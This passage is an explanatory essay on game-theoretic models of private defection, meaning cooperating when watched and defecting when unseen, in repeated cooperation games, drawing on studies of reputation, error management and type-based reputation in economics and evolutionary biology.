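# Reputation, private defection and predictability in iterated cooperation games

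## What is private defection, and what would it mean to outcompete it?

In game theory, to cooperate is to give up something so that someone else benefits, and to defect is to keep it. Players often cooperate because others will hear of it and treat them better later. Private defection is the habit of cooperating when others can see and defecting when they seem unable to. Game theorists and evolutionary biologists have studied whether players with this habit drive out players who cooperate in both settings.

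The economist John List found something close to private defection at American sports-card shows. In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (2005), he sent buyers to dealers' tables with $10 or $30 to spend on old tickets and ticket stubs. The dealers did not know they were in an experiment. Untrained buyers can hardly judge a ticket's condition, and until the spring of 2003 no company graded tickets for a fee. In that period, local dealers, who came to the area's shows regularly and had a reputation to protect, promised a particular quality in 22 sales and delivered less in 18 of them, according to a professional who graded every ticket afterwards. Where a grading service existed or was on its way, local dealers made such promises in 38 sales of cards and tickets and kept them in 18. In a room beside the show floor, where dealers knew List was studying them, none fell short of a promise. The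 pattern suggests that traders' honesty depends on who can check, though List compared groups of sales and did not follow individual dealers from one setting to the next, and even checkable promises failed about half the time.

### The game, and two ways of answering a defection

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R; if both defect, each gets a punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, because T > R and P > S, but both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.

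The donation game is a simple special case. Cooperating costs the giver c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, while Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. The owner loses a little by giving a cap away and the other person gains more, but each does best by keeping their own cap and receiving the other's.

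Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, provided they do not know which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most models therefore assume that each round is followed by another with probability δ, which gives an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or ten when δ is 0.9. The mathematics is nearly the same if the game is certain to continue and δ is the weight players give the next round's payoff relative to the current one's.

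In a repeated game, I can respond to what you did to me. This is direct reciprocity, and its best-known form is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. I can also respond to what you did to others, which is indirect reciprocity. It works through reputation, which is what other players believe about you from seeing or hearing about your past actions. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) explains that indirect reciprocity does not need any two players to meet more than once, but it does need members of the population to keep assessing one another. A private defector exploits the limits of that assessment by defecting when other players are unlikely to see or hear about it.

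Most of the vocabulary comes from the model that Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015) built in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*. In each round one player, the donor, decides whether to help another, the recipient. Other players always see public rounds, but they see private rounds only with probability q. Each player has a good or bad reputation, which everyone agrees on. A player's rule must therefore cover four situations (a public or private round, with a good or bad recipient), and three rules matter most.

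| Player | Public round, partner in good standing | Public round, partner in bad standing | Private round, partner in good standing | Private round, partner in bad standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperator | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Private defector | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| Open defector | defects | defects | defects | defects |

Ohtsuki and colleagues call the private defector a hypocrite. Its rule differs from the honest cooperator's in only one cell, so an observer who sees only public rounds cannot tell the two apart. Unlike a tactical deceiver, which always defects and gives up some payoff to hide it, the private defector does help people in public, and those partners benefit.

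### Hidden from whom?

A defection can be hidden from bystanders but obvious to the person it harms. If a colleague privately promises to share the work and then does none of it, you know even if nobody else does. If the two of you will work together again, you can refuse to cooperate next time. This is direct reciprocity, and it can punish defections that reputation misses. Ohtsuki and colleagues deliberately exclude it by assuming an infinitely large population, in which no two players meet twice and a victim never gets a chance to retaliate. Their results therefore concern reputation alone, and a private defector would do worse in a small group with long memories than in their model.

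Sometimes the victim doesn't notice the defection either. The buyers at the card shows paid for a quality they could not check, and many would have gone home content. A buyer who never has the ticket graded gets no signal of the defection. Jonathan Bendor's model of noisy payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, covers a milder case, in which the victim gets an unreliable signal. A player who cooperates with a defector receives S + e, where e is a random amount that averages zero, and has to infer the partner's move from that sum. If e varies enough, a single bad result could be a betrayal or bad luck. The victim can still detect the defection over many rounds, because a partner who defects in a share f of the rounds lowers the victim's average by fb, while the noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

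A private defector acts on whether it believes it is observed, but its reputation depends on whether it actually is. The dealers in List's experiment thought they were making ordinary sales, but every ticket they sold went to a grader. In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, donors can't make this mistake, because they know which kind of round they are in and, in effect, the odds that someone sees a private one. Outside the model, a player may reveal itself as a defector because it wrongly thinks it is alone, or cooperate for no gain because it wrongly thinks it is watched. Observers can therefore change a private defector's behaviour without watching more often, by making it harder to guess which rounds they watch.

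Philosophers asked this question long before game theory existed. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a shepherd who uses the ring of Gyges, which makes him invisible, to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suspects that a just man with the ring would behave no better. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues with a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that other people will keep such a man in their society only by mistake, and that he cannot count on their mistakes. Hume's "sensible knave" is closest to the private defector, because he follows the general rule of honesty and profits from the exceptions. Hume admitted that he would struggle to argue such a man out of it, and appealed instead to the peace of mind that comes with honesty and to how often knaves overreach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia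 of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf find in both Hobbes and Hume the strategy now called grim, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then never cooperates again. Grim works only if somebody notices the defection, so it does not solve the cases of the ring and the knave, where nobody does.

### Four things that "outcompete" can mean

Glaucon and the knave ask what one person has reason to do. Whether one type of player outcompetes another is a separate question, and "outcompete" can mean at least four things. A player may score more than its partner in one pairing. A type may earn more on average in a mixed population. A type that makes up nearly the whole population may keep out a few newcomers, or a few newcomers may earn more than the majority and spread.

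A small example shows how they differ. Two players meet for ten rounds of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, without knowing in advance how many rounds there will be. The rounds alternate between public and private, starting with a public one. There is no reputation, so players respond only to what their current partner does to them. If a victim notices a defection, cooperation between the two ends for good. The honest player stops giving, and the private defector, who expects this, stops too. If the victim does not notice, the honest player keeps giving. The totals are as follows.

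| Who earns the points | If victims notice | If victims do not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperator paired with an honest cooperator | 20 | 20 |
| Honest cooperator paired with a private defector | 1 | 5 |
| Private defector paired with an honest cooperator | 5 | 25 |
| Private defector paired with a private defector | 2 | 10 |

A private defector outscores every honest partner it meets, by 5 to 1 or by 25 to 5. But if pairs form at random, nine players in ten are honest, and victims notice defection, honest cooperators average 18.1 points and private defectors 4.7. Honest players do better overall because most of their partners are also honest, and two honest players earn 20 points each when paired. They stay ahead as long as they make up more than one-sixteenth of the population.

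If victims do not notice, that advantage disappears. Private defectors then earn 5 points more than honest cooperators in every mix, because they keep the 5 points that honest players give up to make five private gifts. Honest players can come out ahead only if they meet one another more often than chance. Suppose the population is half and half and each player meets its own kind four times in five. Honest cooperators then average 17 points and private defectors 13. The two types break even when each meets its own kind two times in three. Such sorting occurs in some models, such as those where players deal with their neighbours and copy whichever neighbour does best.

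William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let a player outscore its partner, and called them extortionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one whose user always gains twice as much over the mutual-defection payoff as the partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner's best reply is to cooperate unconditionally and take 2.25 points a round while the extortioner takes 3.5. Yet when Christian Hilbe and colleagues let strategies evolve, players in populations of more than ten spent virtually no time near such strategies, because extortioners do badly against each other. Tit for tat, by contrast, at best draws level with its partner over a long game, but it had the top score in both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

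### Stability and growth

Evolutionary game theory makes the two results about newcomers precise. Let V(i, j) be what strategy i earns against strategy j. In the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, strategy i is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival j, either V(i, i) is greater than V(j, i), or the two are equal and V(i, j) is greater than V(j, j). This means that a rare newcomer either earns less against the majority than the majority earns against itself, or earns the same but does worse against other newcomers than the majority does.

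In the example where victims notice, either type can keep the other out once it is common, provided pairs form at random. Among honest cooperators, each earns 20 points per meeting, while a rare private defector earns 5. Among private defectors, each earns 2, while a rare honest cooperator earns 1. A few honest newcomers could still get a foothold if more than about one in nineteen of their meetings were with each other, because the 20 points from those meetings would make up for the rest. If victims do not notice and pairs form at random, private defectors can spread when rare and keep honest cooperators out once common.

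Replicator dynamics describe what happens between the extremes. In each generation, a strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its own payoff divided by the population's average payoff. In the example where victims notice, if the two strategies start in equal numbers, honest cooperators average 10.5, private defectors 3.5 and the population 7, so the honest share rises from 50 per cent to 75, and to about 91 a generation later. If only 5 per cent of players start out honest, their share falls instead. The rule can also describe people who gradually copy more successful strategies, with no births or deaths. Some theorists think people switch straight to the most successful strategy they see, which calls for a different rule and can give different results.

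Whether a strategy is stable depends on which rivals the modeller allows. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) shows that if all rivals are allowed, no strategy in the repeated game is evolutionarily stable. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as the others, so they can become numerous by chance. Unconditional defectors, which could not have invaded the original population, can then invade by exploiting the cooperators. In the paper's simulations, where payoffs are equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1 plus one point per round for every player, populations swing repeatedly between cooperation and defection.

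Ohtsuki and colleagues avoid this by considering only the sixteen rules that their four situations allow. They test stability by computer, giving one rule 99 per cent of the population and a rival 1 per cent, then checking whether the rival's share has grown after a long run. Among those sixteen, honest cooperators can be stable if others see private rounds often enough, given the benefit at stake, and judge them by a suitable norm. But open defectors are stable under all 256 norms in the model. For some settings, honest cooperators, private defectors and open defectors are all stable, and the type that prevails depends on which was common at the start.

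## When does defecting in private pay a single player?

Hume's knave can decide whether to cheat his current partner this time by comparing the chance that the partner finds out with a threshold. The threshold depends on the benefit b, the cost c and the weight δ that he puts on the next round.

### The threshold

We return to the donation game, with a partner who plays grim, which means it stops cooperating for good once it discovers a defection. The current round is private, so the partner discovers a defection only with probability q.

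Defecting saves the player c at once. Continued cooperation would bring b − c in every later round. A payoff one round away counts for δ of its face value, a payoff two rounds away for δ², and so on, so the player's future with this partner is worth (b − c)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which sums to δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). A player whose defection comes to light loses all of that. Defecting therefore pays when

c > q × δ(b − c)/(1 − δ),

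or, rearranged, when q is below c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. Defecting saves the player 1 but risks losing 18, so private defection benefits the player only if q, the probability that the partner discovers it, is below 1/18, or about 0.056. If δ is 0.8, future cooperation is worth 8 and the threshold rises to 0.125.

The same threshold applies to a player who defects in every private round. Suppose a share p of rounds is public. While the partnership lasts, a private defector earns b − pc in an average round, and each round has a (1 − p)q chance of ending the partnership. The defector's expected total is (b − pc)/(1 − δ(1 − (1 − p)q)), against (b − c)/(1 − δ) for an honest cooperator. When the two totals are equal, p cancels out and q equals the threshold above, because adding private rounds increases the chances to save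 c and the chances to get caught in the same proportion. With half of the rounds private and δ at 0.9, an honest cooperator expects 20 points, while a private defector expects 17.2 if q is 0.1 and 22.0 if q is 0.03.

The threshold falls quickly as players become more patient or cooperation becomes more valuable. With c = 1, private defection pays if the chance of discovery is below these values:

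| Weight of the next round (δ) | b = 1.5 | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any chance | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

In the top left case, δb is less than c, and even certain discovery would not deter the player.

Whether a player gains from defecting in private depends largely on how the partner responds to discovering it. If the partner refuses to cooperate for five rounds and then starts again, the player risks 7.4 points at b = 3 and δ = 0.9, and the threshold rises to about 0.14. The threshold also rises in populations where a bad reputation wears off. If the partner plays tit for tat, the player can make amends by cooperating through one round of retaliation. The player then loses the benefit b one round later, which is worth δb = 2.7, so it gains from private defection if q is below about 0.37.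 Gossip lowers the threshold. A player who would permanently lose five such partnerships at once risks 90 points, and gains from defecting only if the chance of discovery is below about one in 90.

### Mistaking an observed round for a private one

Players often have to guess whether anyone is watching. Suppose others observe half of all rounds and notice every defection they observe, and the player has a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time. In 100 rounds, 45 of the 50 unobserved rounds and five of the 50 observed rounds look private. Others therefore observe five of the 50 rounds that look private, or 10 per cent.

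At δ = 0.9, defecting in a round that looks private saves the player 1 point. But one time in ten someone is watching, and the player then loses 18 points, for an expected loss of 1.8. The player should therefore cooperate. At δ = 0.8 the expected loss is only 0.8 points, so the player should defect.

Whether private defection pays depends on how often others observe rounds, as well as on the cue's accuracy. If others observed 80 per cent of rounds, a round that looks private under the same cue would have a 31 per cent chance of being observed. If they observed 10 per cent, the chance would be 1.2 per cent, and defection would pay at δ = 0.9.

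Observers can also discourage private defection by making the player's cue less accurate. With half of all rounds observed, a player at δ = 0.9 whose cue is right 95 per cent of the time gains by defecting when the cue indicates privacy, because the 5 per cent chance of being observed is just under the threshold. If observers reduce the cue's accuracy to 90 per cent, the player does better to cooperate. But a player with two independent cues, each 90 per cent accurate and both indicating privacy, faces only a 1.2 per cent chance of being observed and should defect. Uncertainty makes a private defector require more evidence of privacy, but it will still defect when it has enough.

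Biologists call this kind of reasoning error management. If one mistake is much more harmful than another, a good rule leads to the less harmful one more often. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, give the example of a meerkat that hears an alarm call. Running from a false alarm wastes some time and energy, while ignoring a real one may be fatal, so a meerkat that always runs can do well despite many needless escapes. They suggest that people may have evolved to behave as though others observe them most of the time, if there is "even a slight possibility" of observation and looking unhelpful does them more harm than helping unseen. The threshold shows that when the possibility is slight, looking unhelpful has to be much more harmful than helping unseen. At b = 3 and δ = 0.9, a player with a 3 per cent chance of being observed still gains by defecting in private.

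### Mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting

A similar mistake is to treat someone you will meet again as a stranger. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, imagine a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a taxi with another man. At a job interview the next day, the traveller discovers that the man is the head of the department.

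In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues simulated how natural selection would act on this mistake. In each generation, 500 agents formed random pairs and played a donation game, either for one round or for an uncertain number of rounds. Before choosing, each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher if the game was repeated, but the cues for the two kinds of game overlapped. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit for tat, while those that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with small mutations, for 10,000 generations. Across thousands of runs, the researchers varied the share of one-round games from 10 to 90 per cent, the average length of repeated games from 2 to 100 rounds, the benefit from 1.5 to 10 times the cost,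 and how far the cues overlapped.

In one set of runs, agents formed the most accurate beliefs the cue allowed, and evolution set how often they cooperated in games they believed would last one round. At the start, they almost never did. In the main examples, b was three times c and half of the games lasted one round. When the belief that a game was one-shot was wrong 16 per cent of the time, agents evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the games they believed were one-shot if repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent if they averaged ten. With a sharper cue, which made that belief wrong 7 per cent of the time, and repeated games averaging ten rounds, they cooperated in 47 per cent.

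In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution determined how much evidence they needed. With the same modest benefits, they evolved to cooperate in about 60 per cent of games that really were one-shot and to defect in only 1 per cent of repeated games. Cooperation in one-shot games still evolved when the cooperative strategy was grim trigger and agents who meant to cooperate defected by accident one time in 20.

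The threshold for private defection explains these numbers. In a repeated game averaging ten rounds, an agent paired with a tit-for-tat player earns 20 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting throughout. Wrongly treating the game as one-shot therefore loses the agent 17 points, while wrongly treating a one-shot game as repeated loses it 1. Cooperating is the better choice if the chance of repetition is above one in 18, or 5.6 per cent, which is the same as the threshold at δ = 0.9, where games also average ten rounds. For five-round games the threshold is 12.5 per cent. A 16 per cent chance of repetition is above both thresholds, but a 7 per cent chance is barely above the lower one, and some partners also defect by mistake, which narrows the margin further. This small margin probably explains why cooperation settled at only 47 per cent.

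Delton and colleagues expected the same asymmetry to make people wary of defecting when they believe a partner will not notice, but they did not model this. They also thought the effect would be stronger if third parties heard about the defection. The matching algebra supports the first idea if a discovered defection ends the relationship.

*Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* (Zefferman, 2013) challenges a requirement in the original simulations that an agent that defected in the first round keep defecting, which meant it could never repair the relationship. When Zefferman instead had these agents cooperate after the first round, cooperation in one-shot games became less common. In another version, he added tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and gave defectors a strategy that defects once, cooperates once and then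 plays grim. One-shot cooperation almost vanished under all 750 combinations of settings, and agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game would be repeated.

Repentance makes defection much less risky. At b = 3 and with ten-round games, a repentant defector facing tit for tat loses only the 2.7 points calculated earlier, so cooperating in the first round is better only if the chance of repetition is above 37 per cent, far higher than the 16 and 7 per cent in the original examples. An agent that defects once against tit for two tats loses nothing, so it should defect once however likely the game is to continue.

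Delton and Krasnow replied that their model predicts all of this. If the best opening move is to defect even in a relationship that is certain to last, a player loses nothing by mistaking that relationship for a single meeting. They had assumed that reciprocity exists and asked what uncertainty adds to it, while Zefferman wanted to explain why cooperation evolves. He thinks people mostly learn their own group's norms, which may or may not favour cooperating with strangers.

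I find the reply's logic convincing, but it leaves the original claim more conditional than it first appeared, because uncertainty protects cooperation only where partners are slow to forgive. Raihani and Bshary say that experiments will have to show whether people forgive someone who defects at first and then cooperates. They also point out that people can choose their partners in everyday life. Someone who defects at a first meeting may then lose a valuable relationship because the other person leaves before the defector can make amends.

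In *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) showed that one-shot cooperation does not reliably evolve once agents can change their behaviour as they learn how long a relationship will last, which the original model does not allow. They also showed that, where it does evolve, an unbiased rational player would behave in the same way. That agrees with the arithmetic above, since an agent that cooperates at a 16 per cent chance of repetition need not overestimate that chance for it to exceed the thresholds of 5.6 and 12.5 per cent.

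### How long a false reputation lasts

Observers who cannot tell a defection from bad luck have to judge a player by a series of outcomes, so a player can keep a good reputation for some time after it starts defecting in private.

Suppose that honest players produce bad outcomes in 5 per cent of rounds and a private defector in 20 per cent. If every secret defection produces a bad outcome, and 5 per cent of the other rounds end badly by chance, the private defector defects in a fraction f of about 0.16 of all rounds. An observer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the player is honest, and will act only when the odds reach 99 to 1 that the player is a private defector.

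Each outcome multiplies the odds that a player is honest by the outcome's probability for an honest player divided by its probability for a private defector. A bad outcome therefore divides the odds by four (0.05/0.20), and a good outcome multiplies them by about 1.19 (0.95/0.80). Taking natural logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, in units called nats. A bad outcome lowers the log odds by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and a good outcome raises them by 0.17 nats. A private defector's log odds therefore fall by an average of 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.14 nats a round.

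An observer who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of honesty needs 2 × ln 99 = 9.19 nats of evidence to reach 99 to 1 against. At 0.14 nats a round, this takes about 66 rounds on average, or slightly more in practice because bad outcomes move the odds in large jumps. For roughly the first 33 rounds, the observer still thinks the private defector is probably honest.

The observer could act sooner by accepting weaker evidence. If it gave up on players as soon as the odds were even, it would catch the private defector in about half the time. But it might wrongly reject up to one in 99 honest players, compared with at most one in 9,801 under the stricter standard.

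If a more careful private defector produces bad outcomes only 10 per cent of the time, it gives the observer just 0.021 nats of information a round, and the observer needs about 445 rounds to expose it. It defects a third as often as the greedier player but lasts nearly seven times as long, so it makes about 23 secret defections before exposure, compared with the greedier player's ten.

Whether a private defector gains overall depends on how much it values the future. Suppose the greedier player loses its reputation at round 66 and gets no cooperation afterwards, again with b = 3 and c = 1. At δ = 0.9, it gains about 1.6 points in present value from its secret defections and loses only 0.02 from the missing cooperation, because that loss starts so late. At δ = 0.99, it gains 7.7 points and loses 103. With exposure at round 66, it breaks even when δ is about 0.96.

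### Reputation as doubt about a player's type

The observer in this example does not know which type of player it faces. Economists have developed a theory of reputation based on this kind of uncertainty. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982) used such uncertainty to explain why selfish players might cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even when both know which round is the last.

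Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and I think there is a 1 per cent chance that you are committed to tit for tat and a 99 per cent chance that you will defect from the start. I could cooperate until you defect or we reach the last round, and then defect. I would probably score 1 point less than by always defecting, but if you are committed I would score 2 points more for every round except the last. This is worthwhile if the game lasts at least 51 rounds. If you are selfish and understand my reasoning, you have a motive to act as if you were committed to tit for tat, and to start defecting only near the end. Kreps and colleagues showed that in a long game this small doubt can sustain cooperation in all but a limited number of rounds.

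Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) studied one long-lived player who meets a series of others, each for a single round. An example from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2004) illustrates their argument if we think of the long-lived player as a trader. Each day the trader either does honest work or cuts corners, while a new customer decides whether to trust the trader. The trader gets 2 for honest work and 3 for cutting corners if the customer is trusting, or 0 and 1 if the customer is wary. Customers do best to trust the trader if they think honest work is more likely than not. If the game lasted only one day, the trader would cut corners, the customer would be wary, and the trader would get 1.

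Suppose customers see everything the trader has done and initially see a 1 per cent chance that it is committed to honest work. A selfish trader can imitate the committed type by working honestly every day. A customer is wary only if they put the chance of honest work that day at one half or less, so honest work that day at least doubles later customers' belief in the committed type. A belief of 1 per cent can double only six times before passing 100 per cent, so at most six customers are ever wary. Six bad days barely lower a patient trader's average payoff, so it can average close to 2, which economists call its Stackelberg payoff. This is what the trader could earn if it could publicly commit to the best course of action.

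Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended the result to customers who see only imperfect signals of what the trader did. Suppose that honest work turns out well 95 per cent of the time and cutting corners 80 per cent. If customers are certain that the trader is selfish, even a very patient trader averages at most 1.67, by the formula in Cripps and colleagues, because customers can discourage it from cutting corners only by punishing bad outcomes, some of which are bad luck. If customers think there is any chance that it is committed to honest work, a sufficiently patient trader can count on nearly 2 in every equilibrium.

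### Why such reputations eventually disappear

The selfish trader is close to a private defector, since customers never see its choices and it works honestly only when that pays. The committed trader is like an honest cooperator. Cripps and colleagues proved that, in every equilibrium, customers' belief that a selfish trader is committed falls to zero over time with probability one.

Their main theorem concerns a long-lived player with a fixed δ below 1, whose type never changes, and a series of short-lived players who know the whole public history. It also needs these conditions:

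- Any outcome can follow any action, so no single outcome proves what the long-lived player did.
- Over many rounds, the frequencies of outcomes would reveal any action that the long-lived player kept repeating.
- The short-lived players have exactly one best response to the committed type's behaviour.
- A selfish player facing that response would do better in a single round by departing from the committed behaviour.

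The proof assumes that customers never find out the selfish trader's type, and derives a contradiction. After seeing many outcomes, customers can remain unsure only if they expect both types to behave almost identically. They will then trust the trader, and a bad outcome will barely change their minds. If, for example, they think a selfish trader cuts corners only 1 per cent of the time, they expect bad outcomes 5.15 per cent of the time from a selfish trader and 5 per cent from a committed one. A bad outcome then lowers odds of 99 to 1 in favour of commitment only to about 96 to 1. The selfish trader can gain a point by cutting corners with almost no harm to its reputation, so it will do so more often than customers expect. This contradicts the equilibrium requirement that customers predict its behaviour correctly.

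If customers saw every choice, a reputation could last forever, because cutting corners once would reveal the trader's type, and fear of that could keep it honest. When bad luck could also explain a poor result, a single lapse doesn't reveal the trader's type, so the trader loses that reason to stay honest, and many small lapses eventually expose it. Play then follows an equilibrium of the game in which customers know the trader's type from the start. In the example, there can be equilibria in which the trader very probably ends up cutting corners every day with customers who never trust it.

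The result depends on the trader's type staying the same. If a shop can change hands without customers knowing, an old record is weaker evidence about today's owner. Cripps and colleagues point to models in which types change over time and reputations can matter indefinitely. Such changes could help a private defector, because customers might attribute the bad record to a previous owner, but they also give an honest new owner a chance to restore the shop's reputation.

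### When exposure comes too late

A player can be certain of eventual exposure and still gain from private defection. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial belief, consider a player patient enough to exploit it, and add up that player's payoff from the start. Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and look at the distant future, when the belief has become too weak to help. Both results hold in the same game, so a selfish trader can earn almost as much as if it had committed to honest work, and be found out later. Later customers may be worse off as a result, and Cripps and colleagues suggest that customers may care about their place in the queue.

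Delayed discovery also raises the simple threshold. If the partner discovers a private defection only after ten more rounds of cooperation, the loss shrinks by a factor of δ¹⁰. At δ = 0.9 the loss falls from 18 to 6.3, and a player gains on average by defecting in private if the chance of discovery is below 0.16, nearly three times the original threshold.

Short records can prevent exposure. For example, observers might see only a player's last 20 outcomes, and each new observer might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of honesty. The private defector who produces bad outcomes 20 per cent of the time will average four per record. A record with four bad outcomes is about 16 times as likely from a private defector as from an honest player, but the odds still favour honesty by 6 to 1. To reach odds of 99 to 1 against honesty, an observer would need to see at least nine bad outcomes. Only about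 1 per cent of the private defector's records are that bad, and newer outcomes soon replace the bad ones.

A player may also escape its record by taking a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied communities such as online marketplaces, where people can easily return under another identity. If a player that gets caught can give up 5 points for a new identity, and others trust newcomers at once, it loses 5 points by being caught instead of 18. At b = 3 and δ = 0.9, this raises the threshold from 0.056 to 0.2. If a new identity requires no points and newcomers still get full trust, the player loses nothing by being caught.

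Communities can respond by making newcomers earn trust, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. When q is 0.1, private defection is unprofitable only if a player loses more than 10 points by starting again. Partners could impose that loss by refusing to cooperate with anyone new for eight rounds, but an honest newcomer would then expect 8.6 points from a partnership instead of 20. Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person a single pseudonym that they cannot replace, so that people could stay anonymous but could not abandon a bad record.

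## Can honest cooperators outcompete private defectors in a population?

A single player can treat its partners' behaviour as fixed. In a population, the reward for a good reputation depends on how many others help players who have one, and that number changes as types spread or disappear. For example, an honest cooperator surrounded by private defectors gets help only in public rounds, even though it also cooperates in private.

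Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out when each of their sixteen rules can resist invasion. If a share p of rounds is public and others see each private round with probability q, they observe a share Q = p + (1 − p)q of all rounds on average. Everyone shares a social norm, which sets the donor's reputation to good or bad after an observed round. The new reputation can depend on whether the round was public, on the recipient's reputation and on whether the donor helped. That makes eight cases, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible norms.

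### The value of a good reputation

We can test a rule by supposing that everyone follows it and asking whether one player could gain by changing any of its four responses. The answer depends on v, how much more a player can expect to receive in good standing than in bad standing.

None of the 256 norms takes the donor's previous standing into account, so the next act that others observe replaces the old reputation. A reputation therefore lasts 1/Q rounds on average. Among honest cooperators, a player in good standing receives b each time it is the recipient, and a player in bad standing receives nothing. If players give and receive equally often, v = b/Q.

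An honest cooperator who defects once in private saves c and loses v with probability q. Honesty is therefore stable, under a suitable norm, if c is less than qb/Q, or

b/c > Q/q.

Public rounds pose no further difficulty. Others are certain to see a public defection, and v is always greater than c.

Among private defectors, a good reputation brings help only in public rounds, so it is worth less: v = pb/Q. Helping in public is worthwhile only if this exceeds c, so private defection can be stable only if

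b/c > Q/p.

A good reputation brings no benefit among open defectors. A lone helper loses c and gets nothing in return, so open defection is stable under all 256 norms.

With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all rounds public, honesty requires others to see at least one private round in five (0.2). At that threshold, Q is 0.6 and v is 5, so a private defection saves 1 point but has a one-in-five chance of losing 5. The threshold was only 0.056 for a player with δ = 0.9 facing a partner who never forgives. Reputation deters less in this model because a private defector can regain a good reputation with one observed act of help, which takes 1.7 rounds on average.

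The ratio Q/q equals p/q + 1 − p, which rises with p. Adding public rounds thus makes honesty in private harder to sustain, because each one gives a private defector another chance to restore its reputation. If b is five times c and others see one private round in ten, honesty is stable only when fewer than 44 per cent of rounds are public.

Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore predicted that people will help less in private where private encounters are rare and seldom seen, and they called for experiments to test this. Hong, Lam and colleagues (2022) later reported two laboratory experiments in which a larger public sphere made people less generous in private. It also made them less generous in public, which the reputation model does not predict, so the experiments support the prediction but do not confirm the mechanism behind it.

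### Four combinations of publicity and privacy

The simulations in the 2015 paper used four pairs of values for p and q, with b five times c. They used one norm, under which a donor gets a bad reputation for refusing a recipient in good standing, whether in public or in private, and a good reputation for any other observed act.

This norm rewards donors whom others see being kind in private, so it adds a second condition, that private defectors must not gain by switching to honesty. This requires qv < c. Since v = pb/Q, b/c must be below Q/(pq).

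| p | q | Q | Honesty needs b/c above | Private defection needs b/c above | and, under this norm, below | Stable at b/c = 5, besides open defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 7 | both |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 1.03 | 10.3 | private defection only |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 8.2 | 10.3 | honesty only |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | honesty; private defection only under other norms |

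In the last row, b/c exceeds both Q/q and Q/p, so each type is stable under some norm. But under the norm in the simulations, others see so many private rounds that a private defector would do better to become honest. Private defection survives in this row only if the norm ignores private actions, or at least does not reward private help.

In the simulations, observers assigned the wrong reputation 3 per cent of the time. Some runs began with 99 per cent of players following one rule and the rest divided among the other fifteen, while others began with equal numbers following each of the sixteen. The outcomes agreed with the algebra. No two rules earned exactly the same amount, so the populations were not open to the slow drift that lets unconditional cooperators undermine tit for tat. The errors probably explain this, because they ensure that some players are always in bad standing, and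 helping such players earns a different amount from refusing them.

When b is more than twice c, at least one of the two types can be stable for any p and q. Below that ratio, both can be unstable. At b/c = 1.5 with p and q both 0.25, each type needs a ratio above 1.75, so open defection is the only stable rule. Private defectors help too rarely to make a good reputation worth having, and observers see too few private rounds to deter private defection.

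### Which norms protect honesty

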